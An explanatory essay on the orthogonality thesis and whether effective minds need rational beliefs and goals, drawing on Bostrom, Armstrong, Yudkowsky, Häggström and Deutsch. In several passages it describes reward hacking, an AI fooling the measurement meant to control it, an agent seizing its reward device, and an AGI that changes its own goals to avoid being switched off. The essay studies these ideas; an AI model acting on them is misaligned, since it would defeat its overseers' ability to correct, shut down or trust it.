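# Whether an effective mind must have rational beliefs and goals, and whether a highly capable but irrational AI is unlikely

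## What it means for a mind to be effective and to be rational

Philosophers have long asked how far a mind's abilities depend on the quality of its beliefs and goals, and more recently researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked the same question. Imagine a machine that plans better than any human. It runs factories, designs medicines and outmanoeuvres its rivals, often in circumstances that nobody prepared it for. Could this machine also believe that the Earth is flat, or care about nothing except the number of paperclips in the world? Some thinkers say this is impossible or very improbable, because such bad beliefs or goals would make the machine fail long before it became so capable. Others see no obstacle, at least to its having such goals.

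In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and another whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. These examples need only a minimal notion of belief and goal. A machine's beliefs are whatever it relies on as its picture of the world, and its goals are the outcomes it steers towards. A machine can have beliefs and goals in this sense whether or not it has experiences.

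### Effectiveness and two kinds of rationality

A mind is effective, or capable, to the extent that it achieves results across many tasks and circumstances, including unforeseen ones. Some AI researchers define intelligence similarly. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from over 70 earlier ones: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not mention truth or decency. Bostrom uses "intelligence" slightly differently, to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Because this includes prediction, a mind that is highly intelligent in his sense must already be right about many things.

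The philosophers Müller and Cannon warn that "intelligence" can shift between two meanings. One is the skill of a good foot soldier, who finds clever ways to carry out an order. The other is the skill of a good general, who must also work out which objectives still matter as the battle changes, and may give up a battle to win the war. "Effectiveness" is the safer word because it leaves open whether getting results takes only the soldier's skill or the general's as well.

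Epistemic rationality is the practice of forming and revising beliefs in ways that tend to make them accurate. A belief formed this way can still be false, as when a careful juror convicts the wrong man because a witness lies well. Instrumental rationality is the practice of choosing means that serve one's goals, whatever the goals are. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a woman who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol from a bottle she believes contains gin. She is instrumentally rational in one sense, because her intention fits her desire and her belief, but she doesn't get her drink because the belief is false. This is the simplest reason for thinking that effectiveness depends on accurate beliefs.

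Goals also come in two kinds. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. If a student takes a night job to pay for a nursing course, the job is an instrumental goal. She may want to be a nurse for its own sake or as a means to something further, but the chain eventually ends in a final goal.

David Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*, gives the classic argument that reason cannot set our final goals. Reason, Hume argued, only discovers facts and connections, especially between causes and effects, and such knowledge cannot move anybody who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Motivation has to come from a "passion", his word for desires and emotions alike. A passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false in the way that a belief can.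 Hume concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and that a man who would rather see the world end than have a scratch on his finger makes no error of reason. He allowed only two senses in which people may call a desire unreasonable. It may rest on a false supposition, as when somebody longs for a fruit that in fact tastes foul, or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, he insisted, the fault lies in the judgement, and the desire gives way once the person sees the mistake. Hume's argument therefore exempts final goals from rational criticism, but not false beliefs.

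People still appeal to his view. The psychologist Steven Pinker did so on Joseph Walker's podcast, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, when he asked why a powerful computer should mind being a slave if its goals are independent of its intelligence.

### Three senses of "sound goals"

Someone who says that a capable mind needs sound goals may mean that its goals must be consistent, that they must be open to criticism and revision, or that they must be worth pursuing. These are different requirements, since an ordinary person's goals can meet some of them and not others.

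A retired bookkeeper wants to own the largest collection of beer mats in his county. He plans his holidays around it, never swaps a rare mat for a common one, and turns down every invitation that clashes with a collectors' fair. His goals are consistent, but he doesn't open this one to criticism. When his daughter points out that he is spending the money for the new roof, he changes the subject, as he has done for years. Most people would also say the collection is hardly worth a decade of his life, though he would disagree.

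Suppose that he hears his daughter out, thinks about it for a week, and goes on collecting. His goal is now open to criticism, but it is no more worthwhile than before. Or suppose that he gives up the mats and resolves to spend every afternoon looking after his grandchildren and every afternoon helping at the hospice. Both aims are worthwhile, and he would gladly revise either of them, but they are inconsistent because he can't do both at once.

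Consistency is the least demanding of these standards. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, illustrate it with a person who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Consistency requires him to give up one of these beliefs, but doesn't determine which. The standard is just as undemanding for goals. *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, who knows that pressing a certain button will do it, and who intends to press it. His desire, belief and intention are consistent. Anyone who calls him irrational has to fault the goal itself, which requires a view about what is worth pursuing.

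### The dependence claim and the orthogonality thesis

The dependence claim is that a mind's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of its beliefs (the belief part) and the soundness of its goals (the goal part). "Sound" has three senses, so the goal part is three claims, and a person can hold one while rejecting another. The physicist David Deutsch, who spoke with Pinker in the conversation that Walker hosted, defends the claim about revision, that a creative system must be able to change its values or it will run into a dead end. Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), also ties ability to goals, but his account goes against the claim about consistency. He holds that a mind serving one rigid goal adapts badly, and that conflicts among human values are a strength because each value keeps the others from extremes. He has in mind people who shift between aims as the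 situation changes, unlike the bookkeeper who makes two promises for every afternoon.

People usually cite the orthogonality thesis against the dependence claim, but the two conflict less than it may seem. Bostrom's thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other.

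Bostrom's orthogonality thesis conflicts with the claim that an effective mind must be rational if rationality requires worthwhile goals. If a superb planner could devote itself to making paperclips, and huge numbers of paperclips are worthless, then high ability does not require worthwhile goals. There is no conflict if rationality requires only consistency, since a machine that ranks every outcome by the number of paperclips is about as consistent as an agent can be. The thesis also allows for a mind that reviews its goals from time to time and keeps the paperclips. It conflicts with the further claim that any sufficiently able mind would abandon the paperclips after such a review. Müller and Cannon see a wider conflict, because they take the thesis to require goals that stay fixed however intelligent the system becomes.

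Even on whether a capable mind needs worthwhile goals, the thesis rules out only the strictest claim, that a capable mind with a worthless goal cannot exist. Because it concerns only what is possible "in principle", it is compatible with the view that worthless goals make a mind somewhat weaker, or that capable minds seldom have them. Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

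The orthogonality thesis does not imply that false beliefs are harmless. Bostrom expects that better reasoning will usually help an agent get what it wants, though he allows that some incoherent beliefs do little harm. The thesis is therefore compatible with the belief part of the dependence claim. A follower of Hume might well accept both, and would then say that the imaginary machine could care only about paperclips but could not get far while believing that the Earth is flat.

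### From "depends" to "unlikely"

Suppose that the dependence claim is true. It does not yet follow that a highly capable but irrational AI is unlikely. The inference needs three more premises:

1. The dependence is strong, so that a mind with the bad belief or goal loses enough ability to fall out of the highly capable class.
2. The dependence covers the particular belief or goal in question.
3. The people who build AI systems do not get round it.

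It matters how strongly effectiveness depends on rationality, because a real dependence can be slight. A runner's speed depends on her shoes, for example, but a champion in poor shoes still beats nearly everybody.

Coverage matters because some beliefs don't affect how well a mind does its tasks. The bookkeeper can balance his accounts even if he thinks the Moon landings were a hoax, but a navigator who acted on a belief that the Earth is flat would fail. Bostrom notes that in standard models of decision, information that will never affect any of an agent's decisions has zero value to it. The wider a mind's range of tasks, the fewer of its beliefs are irrelevant to them. The premise is therefore easier to defend for a machine that does everything than for one that only keeps accounts.

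A highly capable but irrational AI may rarely arise by accident, but developers who want one may still be able to build it if they can pay for enough attempts. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10% of ordinary designs turn out highly capable, but only 1% of designs with an absurd belief built in do. If developers have no preference and try equal numbers of both, about one in eleven of the capable machines will hold the absurd belief. But a company that wanted the belief and tried 100 such designs would have a 63% chance of getting at least one capable machine (1 − 0.99^100, if the designs succeed or fail independently).

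Bostrom and Heylighen disagree about this premise as it applies to goals. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. Heylighen argues that a company that forced a language model to serve a single goal would get a less creative and less adaptive system that was worse even at that goal. They may disagree partly because Bostrom has in mind designers who can engineer a goal system directly, while Heylighen has in mind systems that absorb values from human text. Neither supports his claim with an experiment.

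Calling a capable irrational mind unlikely is different from calling it impossible or unstable. A single example would refute the claim that such a mind is impossible. It would not refute the claim that one is unlikely, which is about a process that produces minds, such as evolution or a company's way of building machines. An unstable mind could exist but would not stay as it is. Bostrom's example is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long. A mind can also become more rational, as when a capable machine that believes in a flat Earth reads enough ships' logs to drop the idea. One would have to watch a system over time to learn whether it is stable.

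The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, though people easily mistake it for a forecast. In the careful wording of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), skill at means-ends reasoning "doesn't guarantee" that an AI will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This leaves open how likely an AI is to have a given goal, which depends on how people build it.

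### How language models acquire beliefs and goals

Many of the most capable AI systems are language models, which developers make in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers first gather and clean a vast number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model, which is a very large network of adjustable numbers, receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this step over the whole collection. The finished model writes one token at a time, choosing partly at random among the probable ones.

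The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and the procedure adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects people's judgements of the answers. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the result instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, removes the need for human judges. *MInTRL* (2026) describes the method as central to training models for complex reasoning and reports that researchers have extended it to models that use tools over long tasks.

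Pre-training favours what people wrote, errors included, and reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, so neither stage selects for true beliefs or good goals as such. Reinforcement learning tends to remove false beliefs that lower the score, but it can leave others in place. The same holds for goals, and a model may even learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what its designers intended the score to measure. Heylighen is more hopeful about pre-training. He argues that people mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable, so a model that learns to continue their texts picks up ordinary human values and knowledge. If so, a language model begins with some leaning towards worthwhile goals that nobody had to program in, and later training could strengthen or erode it.

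## The case that intelligence can serve any goal

Heylighen's hope depends on the fact that language models learn from human writing, but Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis covers every mind that could exist. Bostrom suggests that human minds form a small, tight cluster among these. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem like opposites, but their brains had the same layers, types of neuron and chemistry. Even an alien would probably share some of our motives, such as avoiding injury, if it had evolved. A machine has a different origin and need not share these motives, so we can infer little about it from the creatures we know.

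The positive argument is that searching for a good plan is the same sort of work whatever the plan is for. A navigation app that can find the quickest way to the hospital can also find the quickest way to the casino once someone changes the destination. Bostrom thinks intelligent planning in general works this way.

Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis, because it blocks an objection. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to believe certain things, for instance that cruelty is wrong, and that these beliefs would move it to act well. If beliefs alone cannot motivate anybody, the objection fails. Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, however, and Bostrom describes three ways in which his thesis could survive without it:

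- Beliefs can motivate, but some standing desire is strong enough to override them.
- A mind can become as intelligent as you like without acquiring the particular beliefs that motivate.
- Engineers can build a system so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire, but which still steers effectively towards a given outcome.

Bostrom doesn't show that any of these is true. But his thesis is only about what is possible, so a critic has to rule out all three to refute it.

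Bostrom's case also benefits from his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This skill is compatible with goals that some philosophers call irrational, such as those of Derek Parfit's imaginary man who is indifferent to any agony that falls on a future Tuesday. It is much less compatible with false beliefs, because they lead to bad predictions. The intelligence axis therefore already includes good beliefs, and only the goals are free to vary. Bostrom does allow that a superintelligent agent may fall short of full instrumental rationality in some domains.

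### Armstrong's argument in three steps

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. His Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong defended it at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, though he granted at the start that it is false "taken literally", because a few odd goals clash with intelligence. His narrower version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. His test for what counts as a goal is loose, so an agent that ends up making ice cream from very different starting points has ice cream among its goals.

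**Such agents can exist.** Armstrong starts with AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. In each round, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. Before acting, it considers every environment that a computer program could generate and discards those that conflict with what it has observed. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs because these are simpler explanations. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining environments.

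AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) gives as a formula. In simplified notation:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and w(μ) is the environment's weight. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of w(μ)V(π, μ) over all environments. AIXI's procedure does not depend on what the reward is for. If its owners reward it for making paperclips, it will pursue that goal as skillfully as it would pursue curing malaria.

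No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, and the computable approximations need enormous resources. Armstrong therefore adds a thought experiment, which imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent a goal and asking it to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve that goal. If the super-agent can succeed, then a capable real-world agent with that goal is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not. Someone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goal, the super-agent would fail, a human society with a million years and vast resources would also fail, and no course of training or evolution could produce such an agent. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

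This shows a little less than he wants. AIXI pursues the reward number rather than what the number is meant to track, so if it gained control of the device that issues rewards, it would have no reason to make more paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, gives the related example of creating huge diamonds. That goal would be hard to fit into this type of agent because it concerns the world rather than the agent's sensory data. The super-agent argument also has a gap. The super-agent would find the best paperclip-maker our world allows, but that machine might still be somewhat less capable than the best machine with another goal.

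**Humans could build them.** The next step assumes that people can build human-level AI. Some designs contain a separate utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which the designers could replace with a different one. Neural networks and human beings have no such part, so Armstrong relies instead on the range of human goals, from those of religious saints to those of people who enjoyed public torture. He argues that we could build an AI with any goal that a person has ever had, most directly by copying that person's brain in software.

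To extend the argument beyond the human range, Armstrong points out that a person with a gun to their head will put great effort into almost any task, and that the gun does not make them less intelligent. Engineers could build a similar threat into a single machine. One part would be highly capable and designed to put its own survival first, while a much simpler part would measure progress towards the goal and punish or erase the capable part if progress stopped. The combined machine would then pursue whatever the simple part measures. But the capable part would do just as well by fooling the measurement, so the design depends on how reliable the measurement is. Armstrong also suggests making random changes to an existing system to give it new goals. He admits that this would probably reduce its intelligence, and that restoring the intelligence would undo some of the change.

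**The result extends to superhuman AI.** Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at this point, because the process that leads to superintelligence might reach only some goals. He says it could fail through "convergence", where all human-designed superintelligences end up with one of a few goals, or through "incompleteness", where large categories of goals are out of reach.

He argues against convergence on the grounds that designers who want an AI to have a certain goal will work to preserve it. Convergence would require every such attempt to fail, even when the designers know about the danger and guard against it. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that does nothing but answer questions accurately. A human-level agent with any goal could ask the oracle what each action would lead to, then choose the one that best serves its goal. Together they would be a superintelligent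 agent with that goal, so anyone who denies the thesis must hold that nobody can build an oracle.

Armstrong concedes that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness. He also says that they make the thesis more likely for agents that humans could build, but do not prove it.

### Being paid for paperclips

In the Arbital article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that an agent that pursues paperclips is possible, because making paperclips is a problem that a mind can solve. The strong form adds that this agent needs no extra complication, inefficiency or mental defect, so its strange goal wouldn't make it clumsy. On this view, pursuing the goal is no harder than the problem of achieving it.

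His test case is an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces many. We could do both without special difficulty, and we would build factories, study metals, and keep ourselves fed. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same two questions. The payment gives us a reason to answer them but plays no part in working out the answers, so the agent can have whatever planning skill we have.

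A competent paperclip-maker will research electromagnetism if doing so leads to more paperclips, even if it doesn't care about electromagnetism for its own sake. It therefore need not lose out to more curious rivals, as one might object. Anyone who predicts that it will neglect physics and make fewer paperclips as a result is assuming that they know a better way to make paperclips than it does.

Arbital describes two ways the strong form could be false. An agent might be able to want paperclips for their own sake only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, while a mind that made paperclips for pay would need no blind spot and could become far more intelligent. Or an agent that redesigns itself might have special trouble keeping the paperclip goal. Yudkowsky counts either discovery as evidence against the thesis. He doesn't count the impossibility of goals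 that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

In the comments on the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called 99% confidence in the thesis far too high if the thesis means that agents with any goal can be equally efficient. He suspected that systems that simply expand their own influence have an advantage, because other systems must spend effort suppressing internal processes that serve themselves. Complex goals might also take slightly more effort to pursue than simple ones.

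Christiano thought the handicap could be real but small. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and the productivity of each varies at random, typically by a factor of two. A project that is 5% less productive on average still has about a 48% chance of being ahead. He added that human values were much more likely to cause such a handicap than the goal of making paperclips. If he is right, a mind's goals do affect how effective it is, but good goals give it no advantage.

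The best direct evidence for the strong form is mathematical. Researchers have specified agents that can rewrite themselves without losing their goals, and the designs leave the choice of goal open. As of early 2017, according to Arbital, the computing time these agents needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions they reasoned about. That is far beyond any practical machine, so the designs don't show whether the choice of goal is equally open for efficient agents.

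Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, restated the thesis in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that it is "almost never that much harder" to pursue a goal for its own sake than as a means. This claim is slightly weaker than "no extra difficulty" and allows for small handicaps like Christiano's.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with tiny titanium cubes instead of paperclips. A parent who sells cubes to feed a family will not stop because cubes are boring, unless something else would feed the family equally well. The two argue that for any mind able to work out how to make cubes for pay, there could be another that does the same calculations and acts on them directly, without needing to be paid. Such a machine could get top marks in an ethics exam because it would know which action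 was the most moral, but it would still choose the action that made the most cubes.

### Why beliefs are not free in the same way

Arbital raises the worry that reasoning which allows intelligent minds to have any goal would also show that some highly intelligent minds think 2 + 2 = 5. One popular argument for the thesis does have this problem. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so a vast number of chances for at least one of them to have any given property, whether that is wanting paperclips or believing bad arithmetic. But this shows only that such a mind is possible, not that it is any good at anything.

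The payment case cannot be adapted to beliefs. An agent that wants paperclips can do physics as well as one that wants people to be happy, but an agent that thinks 2 + 2 = 5 will get its sums wrong whatever it wants. Self-examination also affects beliefs and goals differently. A mind that thinks the sky is probably green but might be blue has a reason to look up and correct itself, because an accurate belief will help it get what it wants. A mind that wants paperclips usually has no similar reason to change its goal, since wanting something else would usually lead to fewer paperclips.

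In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) gives the example of believing that the Moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent agent is less able to reach this conclusion, because intelligence includes the ability to avoid accepting falsehoods.

### Goals that do clash with intelligence

The simplest exception to the thesis that intelligence can serve any goal is Bostrom's example of a mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how a mind with that goal could have become intelligent. He gives another example based on Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system of sufficient power has a true statement that it cannot prove. In his example, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent, but becoming more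 intelligent would make the agent unable to prove it. Arbital's example is the goal of making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. All these goals concern how the agent thinks, and not only what happens in the world. A company is unlikely to want an AI to have any of them, so they barely weaken the thesis.

Armstrong also excludes goals that are too complex. An agent could not function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal took twenty years each time.

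Bargaining produces a more serious exception. An agent normally has a reason to keep its final goal. Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he expects that people would die if he took it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that has a reason to change its goal. This AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's) cares only about paperclips. On reaching human level, it works out that its programmers will probably switch it off. They would not believe a promise to respect their wishes, since an AGI that cared only about paperclips would break the promise as soon as it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, and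 makes the code easy for them to check. The change serves its original goal, because it will make more paperclips with the new utility function than if it is switched off.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI will usually make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its utility function. An AGI that is by far the most powerful agent has no reason to make the change, so the orthogonality thesis holds in full in that case. If it has a few strong rivals, it will probably adjust its goals somewhat. If it has many equal rivals and the slightest disadvantage is fatal, it will replace nearly all its original goals with ones that help it survive. Machines that began with very different goals could then end up with almost the same one.

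Final goals would depend on intelligence in such cases, because a machine not intelligent enough to recognize the bargain would keep its old goal. Miller and colleagues take this to refute what they call the strong thesis, that nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. They accept the weak thesis, that nearly any pairing is possible in some environment. (Yudkowsky uses these labels differently, for claims about how much difficulty a goal adds.) Miller and colleagues added "Strong" to the paper's title when they published it, and they note in the published abstract that nothing in the analysis weakens arguments about the risks of AGI. This is fair, because the pressures they describe favor goals that win allies and deter blackmailers, and such goals may or may not be decent.

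### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon also accuse the thesis's defenders of changing the meaning of "intelligence" partway through the argument. They argue that the warning about superintelligent AI escaping human control assumes a machine skilled at choosing objectives, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds only for skill at carrying out objectives already given. A machine that was skilled at choosing objectives could reflect on its own goals and might drop the bad ones.

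Häggström answers that the machine could reflect on its goals, but that it would need a standard for comparing them. A paperclip-maker that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and will nearly always keep the goal it has. If it did switch to a worthier goal, he says, its original goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, not simply making paperclips.

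This reply protects the thesis by making it true by definition that a pure paperclip-maker never switches goals for moral reasons, but it leaves open whether the machines people build will be pure in this sense. Häggström acknowledges that his argument may be flawed if there are objective moral truths.

The other charge, from a commenter on the Arbital article, is that people defend a version of the thesis that is true but useless, then rely on one that would be useful but is implausible. The true version is Bostrom's, which concerns what combinations of intelligence and goals can exist in principle. It doesn't imply the useful version, that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in practice. Similarly, people with any amount of schooling can have almost any income, but more schooling still tends to go with higher income.

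The language of the debate makes it easy to switch from claims about what is possible to claims about what is likely. To many readers, "orthogonal" suggests zero correlation, and Armstrong's phrase that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals can mean either that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that all are about equally likely. The difference matters because only a small share of possible goals would be good for people, so an intelligent machine given a random goal would almost certainly get a bad one. But developers don't choose goals at random, and the arguments about possibility don't show that their methods are equivalent to doing so.

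Opponents of the thesis sometimes make the same switch. Heylighen takes the thesis to assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and objects that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be true of evolved creatures, and it is a reason to expect their intelligence and values to be correlated, but it doesn't show that a different kind of mind is impossible.

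Defenders answer that they need the thesis only to support modest claims. In the Arbital article, it supports the claims that people could build a nice AI and that, if they tried and failed, the AI would not decide to be nice of its own accord. Armstrong says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* draws a similarly limited conclusion, that we should not be extremely confident before deployment that a very capable AI will not seek power.

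Yudkowsky and Soares predict that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called orthogonality "one of the crucial underpinnings" of their case. Their case depends on it because the danger would largely disappear if intelligence guaranteed good goals, but orthogonality alone cannot support the forecast. The If Anyone Builds It supplement explicitly states that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to give an AI one goal or another. On that question, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a separate claim about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. They believe it most readily produces complex, weird and unintended preferences.

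## The case that an effective mind must be free to revise its beliefs and goals

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis treat a final goal as something that planning starts from and never touches. David Deutsch thinks that no mind capable of creating new knowledge can work like that. Deutsch founded the field of quantum computing, and he takes his view of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper, for whom scientific theories are bold guesses that evidence can test but cannot supply. Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from 2019, extends this view to every mind that thinks, whether human or artificial. His argument goes roughly as follows:

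1. All new knowledge comes from making guesses (conjecture) and finding fault with them (criticism).
2. Nobody can say beforehand which ideas a problem will turn out to need.
3. Objectives are ideas like any others, so a thinking mind has to invent and criticise them too.
4. A mind that cannot criticise some of its ideas, objectives included, will therefore meet problems that it cannot solve.

Deutsch illustrates conjecture with imitation. Somebody who watches a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and collect dry kindling can't usefully copy him without guessing what he is trying to do. Most first guesses are wrong, so the watcher also needs a way to reject them. Deutsch adds that Bayesian updating, the rule for adjusting the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in, is not enough. It can rank the guesses the watcher already has, but it can't add "he is going to light a fire"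 if that isn't among them. The idealised agent AIXI avoids this problem because it starts with every hypothesis that a computer could generate, which no machine that anyone could build can do.

Deutsch gave an example of an unforeseeable idea in the conversation that Walker hosted. If you had asked somebody in 1900 what people would need to know to produce as much electricity as they wanted in 2000, they would not have mentioned the uranium atom, although physicists had just discovered radioactivity. A machine built then that could not think of uranium could never have invented nuclear power, and its makers would not have known that they had left out anything important. Deutsch thinks that every line of research eventually leads outside whatever range of ideas the makers thought sufficient. A restricted machine could make small advances for a while, but in his view these "always run into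 a dead end".

Deutsch uses chess programs to illustrate what it means to exempt an objective from criticism. He says every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from further narrowing the program's search to moves likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. This works because neither the goal nor the rules change. An AGI would instead have to look for a better goal under constraints it doesn't yet know. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. A chess program can't have such thoughts, and Deutsch thinks this inability is what enables it to play.

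Deutsch concludes that forcing a person's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and he offers the near-standstill of prehistoric societies as evidence. On this view, an AGI obsessed with paperclips would get stuck long before it had transformed the planet. But he doesn't say how large the impairment would be or how soon it would show. If it is slight, or takes a century to matter, a machine with a bad fixed goal could do a great deal in the meantime.

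### Error and irrationality

Deutsch calls a mind irrational when it disables its own criticism and so loses the means of finding some of its errors. He borrows William Blake's phrase "mind-forg'd manacles" for this condition. Being wrong is not enough to make a mind irrational in this sense. If knowledge grows by correcting guesses, every mind is wrong about many things at any given time.

The machine that believes the Earth is flat is merely mistaken if it got the idea from bad maps and would drop it after reading a few ships' logs. If it cannot consider the question, it is irrational in Deutsch's sense, and it would be just as irrational if the belief were true. His argument is therefore compatible with a very capable mind that holds many false beliefs, as long as it can get rid of them.

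He writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and he expects some of them to be criminals. He also counts mentally warped or enslaved AGIs among the weapons that enemies of civilisation might use. Obsession would impair the warped ones, which gives some protection against them, but he doesn't rely on it. He proposes raising AGIs as members of an open society with full rights. He told Pinker that the most plausible AI catastrophe is a slave revolt, which people would bring on themselves by forcing AGIs to work for them.

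### Universal explainers

Deutsch talks about AGIs as people because he thinks there is only one kind of general intelligence. He says humans are "universal explainers", meaning they can in principle understand anything that any mind can. When Patel asked him for the argument in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he gave it in two parts.

Deutsch argues that AGIs and humans are capable of the same range of things, including doing science, falling in love, and being good or evil. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory, and he considers the human brain a universal computer. In hardware, an AGI could therefore beat us only in speed and memory, and people could use the same technology to increase their own. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some ideas are permanently beyond us, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch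 replies that if an idea needed special hardware, that hardware would be a kind of computer, so people could build a substitute and connect it to their brains.

Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people have trouble finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could invent the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, unless they had brain damage, but that they lack the background knowledge and a strong enough wish to acquire it. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. This is consistent, but it makes universality a weak guide to what a mind will achieve, because someone can have the capacity all their life and never use it.

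Häggström attacks the argument at this point, as Deutsch makes it in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch concludes from universality that superhuman minds are impossible, and that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". Häggström objected in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) that people have many cognitive shortcomings here and now, whatever they might understand eventually, so robots could still overpower them. In the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), he added that if universality protected us from an army of robots, it would also guarantee that he could not lose a game of chess to Magnus Carlsen.

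An anonymous commenter objected that Deutsch never claimed any such protection. That is fair, since Deutsch says that AGIs could be dangerous. But the chess example still bears on effectiveness. Deutsch's restricted machine gets stuck eventually, while Carlsen can win a game today. A mind that can't revise some of its ideas could stay ahead of open-minded rivals for as long as its speed and existing knowledge were enough.

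The same commenter complained that an AGI built to share human values would pursue its maker's goals, not its own. Häggström answered that everybody gets their goals from sources such as genes, parents and schools, and that if instilling values in a mind enslaves it, then all good parents are slave-owners. Deutsch could accept most of this, because he too compares making an AGI to raising a child. But he condemns raising a child to lack the mental capacity to choose a different path later. So the dispute is mainly about whether a mind must be able to give up the goals it was given.

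### Pinker's question

Pinker asked Deutsch directly why it must. He granted that a creative machine would need access to any kind of knowledge, but he didn't see why its goals should be unconstrained as well. By a goal he meant the sort of thing a thermostat has, a state that the system works to bring about. People could ask a machine for a new melody or a new cure without giving it any desire to get up and walk around. (Pinker isn't worried about machines that turn everything into paperclips, which he calls a preposterous idea.)

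Deutsch replied that a thermostat isn't creative, and that a creative system always has to deal with conflicting goals. A machine looking for ways to generate electricity in 1900 would have to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy. To choose, it would need values and the ability to change them. Otherwise it would get stuck once it had explored everything its original values allowed.

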